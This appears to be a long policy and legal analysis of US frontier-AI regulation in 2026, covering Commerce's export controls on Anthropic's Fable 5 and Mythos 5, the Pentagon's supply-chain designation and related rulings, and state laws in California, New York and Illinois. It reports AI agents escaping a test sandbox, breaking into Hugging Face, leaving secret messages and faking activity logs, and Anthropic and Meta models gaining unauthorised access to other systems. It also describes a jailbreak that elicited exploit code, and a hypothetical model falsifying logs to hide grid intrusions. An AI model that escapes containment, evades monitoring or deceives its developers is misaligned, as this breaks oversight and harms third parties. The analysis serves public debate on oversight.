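Another weakness is that the review happens late, because officials prefer to see models that are nearly ready for release. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent an accident like that. According to Curi, the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release.

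The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 AI agents, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, which draws on an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. De Mooy argues that reviews of individual models are badly suited to such risks, which depend on how agents work together and what tools and data they can access. A benchmark score for one model may be a poor guide to what hundreds of copies can do together.

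The framework also leaves out open models, although review before release is arguably most valuable for them because nobody can recall their weights. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek US government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Including American open models would partly fix the omission, but it would also burden the companies best placed to offer alternatives to Chinese models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry executives on 4 August that they were considering this change.

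## By what powers can the government force a model off the market?

No statute lets a federal official recall an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got the same result against Anthropic by using export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had used procurement law to shut the company out of military work. Lawyers dispute whether either law permits such use, and the courts have so far settled little.

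### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing began with 12 American technology and financial firms, and that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

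That release came on 9 June, when Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Officials knew about the launch in advance. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another told Reuters that the government had approved it (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

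Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials.

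At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

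The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic shut both off for everyone by about 10 p.m. because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June he dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Commerce lifted the controls on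 both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic published four of them, promising to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

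### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*). Lutnick's letter instead emphasized the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might also have tried to copy the model through distillation.

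Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had exposed anything unusual. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

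Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

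Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak itself, since a finding that weaker public models can match adds little to the danger. But officials may have had broader worries. A gap in safeguards that exposes routine tasks can be a sign of other gaps that expose more dangerous ones, and the government had already lost some confidence in how Anthropic chose its partners. The government has not published an assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence supported those worries.

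The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, though a developer has an interest in how such a scale is drawn up.

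### How export controls reached a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once and usually stays private.

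Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to specific customers in China who might be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation fits the stated fear of Chinese and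 Russian spies, but it is a strange basis for an order that applied equally to Canadian civilians.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. The rule can also be a heavy burden for a developer's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to stop foreign staff from reaching a controlled model indirectly, for example through a sales tool that automatically sends it requests.

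An "is informed" letter also avoids most of the usual checks. Kessler said this letter had not needed the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had also skipped the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, who would decide, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

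A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people ask a judge to set aside an arbitrary agency decision. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their statutory powers, but the Supreme Court said in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

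Anthropic did not sue over the export controls, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, filed a case on 23 June arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which lets the government argue that a court has nothing left to decide. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded from the episode that negotiating may get a company faster and better results than suing. If other companies take that advice, judges may not rule on the power for a long time, and Commerce can keep using it.

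### Is using a model an export?

When people use a model over the internet, they send a prompt and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs, and access to the running model.

The government's case is strongest for the weights, because they are the technology itself. But a control limited to the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw that worried officials. It would not affect ordinary users.

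It is harder to say whether the regulations cover the models' outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed help with building a cyberattack tool might qualify. However, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models but no type of answer. He also did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for users had nothing to do with weapons.

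The order restricted access, which is where its legal basis is weakest. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

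Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory may be able to train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, so giving it access would amount to giving it some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a controlled release.

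The analogy isn't perfect, because distillation can be much cheaper than reverse engineering. But distilling a model would take a few heavy users asking questions in bulk. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to find and block them without treating every foreign user as a suspect.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Based on the arguments so far, Bullock seems closer to the truth. Commerce could probably restrict who handles the weights of a frontier model, but to control ordinary use, it would need a new statute or a very deferential judge.

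### The constitutional objections

Bullock also doubted that the order would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The main precedents arose from the government's use of export controls in the 1990s to restrict encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

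This helps a developer that publishes its model more than one that sells access. Fable's users never saw its code, so Anthropic or its customers would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, or that people have a right to receive them. Legion made a related argument, that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials". Judges have only begun to consider such claims. Even if judges accept them, the government could answer that it is restricting a hacking tool rather than an opinion, and courts usually give the government more freedom to regulate what a thing does than what it expresses.

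The First Amendment might still affect how a licensing system must work. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a board that licenses speech must decide quickly and must itself go to court to justify a ban. The June directive set no deadline for a decision and left it to the companies to sue. If judges regarded a licensing law for models as restricting speech, the law would need much better procedures than the directive's.

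Developers could also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under it, courts refuse to read vague or old statutes as granting powers of vast economic and political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised them. Some facts favour applying it to the June order. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had the model, Commerce had never used the power in this way, and Congress was still debating a bill to grant it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but only three of the justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

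Other facts weigh against applying the doctrine. The 2018 act explicitly covers emerging technologies, the order concerned two products of one company, and its stated purpose was national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. A judge who wanted to strike down the order could more simply hold that using a model is not an export. The doctrine would matter more if Commerce extended the same reasoning to every frontier model.

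### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department's power is over its own purchases. Its contract dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on a new internal platform without any usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

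The relationship had been good until then, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work and won an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms or be designated a supply-chain risk.

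Hegseth threatened at the same meeting to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. That law could force a company to provide a model, whereas export controls stop it from doing so. He did not carry out the threat, but it later hurt the government's case because Judge Rita Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company essential to national security one week and a danger to it the next.

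Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. That ban came close to a power to force a model off the market, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services and are all defence contractors. On 3 March Hegseth made a formal designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court.

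Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had argued that the company might use a back door to interfere with Claude after deployment, but later conceded that no such access existed. Lin accepted that the Defense Department could choose its suppliers, but held that it could not impose penalties this broad on so little evidence.

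A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges under the second statute, ruled the opposite way, 2–1, on 25 September. That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile foreign states and other bad actors. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and that "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a technology trade association.

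Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's definition would make a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department thought unreasonable.

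Henderson's warning is persuasive because Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract, which a saboteur would not do. The majority's position is easier to defend as a judgment about who should bear the uncertainty. A military that depends on a model it can't fully inspect has a reason to avoid a supplier with firm views on how the model should be used. But the department could have acted on that reason by ending the contract, without applying a label that no American company had received before.

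The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but doesn't affect sales to the public. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

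### Emergency power and political abuse

There is a good case for letting the government act within hours. A rule with public notice and comment usually takes months, and a model that helped criminals attack hospitals or banks could do great harm in that time. A mistaken order against a model that runs on the developer's own computers is also fairly easy to reverse, since the developer can switch the model back on. Anthropic accepts much of this. On the night of the withdrawal, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

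Commerce's order met few of those standards. Officials gave no written account of the weakness and published no threshold for Anthropic to meet. Some reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. If Commerce required such safeguards of every developer, no frontier model could stay on the market. An administration official told Axios that the government treated Anthropic differently because no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

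The evidence of political motive is mixed. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Lin later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Commerce backed down in less than three weeks. Two weeks after acting against Anthropic, the administration also asked OpenAI, a company on better terms with it, to restrict GPT-5.6. Security concerns alone can explain the order, but an official could just as easily use the same procedure to retaliate against a company.

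Members of both parties have objected to how Commerce used its power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. He also told the committee that companies that stay out of the voluntary review know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models, which suggests that companies are under pressure to take part.

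Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick's order, called two months later for a "kill switch" (Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026)). He was responding to July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days. Wanting an emergency power is consistent with objecting to the one in Lutnick's order.

Export controls would have been little use against that attack anyway. They govern what foreigners can obtain, so they can't stop American engineers from running a dangerous model inside their own company. The regulations also generally exempt published software, which may put open models beyond their reach. Fable 5 went offline for Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship, according to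 HSF Kramer. If Commerce sent the same letter again, Anthropic might be able to comply by blocking only foreigners, which would leave the model available to an American hacker.

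## What do state frontier AI laws require, and do they work?

State laws cover some things that export controls don't, including models that never leave the company that built them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. These developers don't need permission to release a model, and none of the three states has set a level of danger at which they must withhold one.

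### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for each model, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the act sets fines only for large ones.

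Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A million small frauds would not count because they are not a single incident, and a fall in share prices of any size would not count either.

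A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

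A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer has to include little more than basic information such as supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can put all of this in the system card that most leading companies already publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

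The act also covers internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and so are reports of critical safety incidents. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
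- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public can file reports through an online portal, which the office describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

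Regulators will often depend on employees to report problems inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations of the law, but it may not help an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

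The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

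Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version is much closer to California's SB 53 than the one New York passed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

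New York kept some tougher provisions. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement can be fined $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is closer to registration than licensing, since the act gives the office no stated power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

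Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Auditors get access to the unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the act's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

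| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Incident reports go to** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
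| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states use the same computation threshold, revenue threshold and definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. Congress could end that standard by overriding the state laws.

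### An incident in a model that only staff use

Suppose that at noon on 1 February 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its unreleased models has been falsifying its activity logs to hide its attempts to break into a power grid's control systems. Only the company's engineers, who work in California, New York and Illinois, use the model. Nobody has been hurt, and the power is still on.

The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The definition about deception probably applies, because the model deceived its developer outside a test of deception and was trying to do something that could kill many people. The definitions that require death, injury or actual catastrophic harm don't apply. It doesn't matter that the model is unreleased, because the laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it.

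If the company reaches that conclusion straight away, it has until noon on 4 February to tell New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois' emergency agency and attorney general, and until 16 February to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. If it believes the model might still cause an imminent death, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. It does not have to tell the public, and it has no specific duty to tell the power company.

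The company can't be fined under these provisions merely because the incident happened. If it failed to report, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, for a total of $3 million. If the company had earlier violations in New York and Illinois, the total could reach $7 million. California and New York could seek more if the company had also broken its own framework, for example by skipping a promised check of the logs. The acts don't specify how to count violations, so a long cover-up could lead to larger fines than these. If the same incident happened in December 2026, only California's deadline and its $1 million maximum would apply.

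### Compliance since January 2026

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from, for example, deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

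OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework required the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. SB 53 allowed an outside group to point to a specific promise and demand an answer. But the case also shows how easily a company can weaken the law, since OpenAI had written the promise and was the first to interpret it. No fine over the release is publicly known.

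The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July was a harder test because it came close to what California's legislators meant by loss of control. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

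KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack didn't kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and it happened during a safety evaluation. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. California could still argue that the attack didn't show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but the act doesn't specify how large an increase has to be.

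California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and the investigators it invited. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either.

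Nobody outside the state government can say how many incidents developers have reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. That summary will be anonymised and will combine companies' figures. Legislators don't seem to know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

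The published frameworks are easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against a detailed list of criteria, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%, partly because it was only "aiming" to share information with the authorities. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

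These scores measure what companies promised, which may differ from what they did. They are still a useful baseline, because scoring the companies again would show whether the worst performers improved after disclosure became compulsory. SB 53 probably won't change the row of zeros, because it requires a large developer to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not to let them publish their findings.

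### Rules that developers write for themselves

The main limit of these laws is that developers largely choose the rules they have to follow. Before SB 53 passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. If its framework allows it to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing that model doesn't violate the framework.

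The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says SB 53 turns voluntary commitments into legal ones and holds competing companies to the same basic duties. This is a real change from federal consumer law, under which a large developer could avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing. Now the developer must publish a framework and can be fined for not following it, even if no consumer relied on the framework or was harmed.

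But the fines also give companies a reason to avoid promises that are easy to enforce, such as "we will not release a model that scores above X on this test," and to make ones that are nearly impossible to break, such as "we will consider appropriate safeguards." SB 53 also lets a developer loosen a promise that has become inconvenient, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one. Public criticism may discourage this, though KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risk, that several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause development.

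*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends starting with disclosure. It argues that developers hold much of the technical expertise, and that governments need evidence about the risks before they can write good detailed rules. But it doesn't consider SB 53 enough. It wants California to build up independent assessment, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. One author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

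Their argument depends on the state receiving the evidence, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that the definition of an incident is too narrow for that. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring reports when a model escapes its test environment or breaks into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI opposed Wiener's first bill, but since the attack it has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Meanwhile, on 4 September, the legislators behind the three state laws asked the leading companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

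Illinois' audits should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, so the audits won't strengthen a weak framework. New York's new office has more discretion because it can require additional reports, including information about what happened after an incident, without waiting for legislators to amend the law. The act doesn't mention a power to set safety thresholds, so developers in New York will still decide how much risk is acceptable.

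## Should federal law displace state AI laws?

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with one clause in a statute. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI and failed both times. Since then, Trump has used lawsuits, federal agencies and grant money against state AI laws. Much of the dispute is about what, if anything, would replace the state laws.

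### How federal law can defeat a state law

With express preemption, judges only have to decide how far Congress's preemption clause reaches. Implied preemption takes two forms. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, and it voids even state laws that agree with the federal one. The usual example is the safety of nuclear power plants.

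Congress has passed no frontier safety law for courts to apply in this way, so opponents of state AI laws also rely on the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such a challenge to an AI law to depend on whether a developer can comply in one state alone. A developer can estimate where its users are from their internet addresses. But if the only practical way to comply is to change the model for everyone, a judge would have to weigh that burden against the benefits to the state.

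States start with an advantage in such cases. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A developer that challenged California's reporting rules on this ground would probably lose.

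### One audit rule under three federal laws

Suppose a state required every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and publish the findings. This would be stricter than the annual audit Illinois requires.

If Congress required developers to publish a safety framework and forbade states to demand more, the audit rule would be void. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks, and a federal agency could punish those that didn't.

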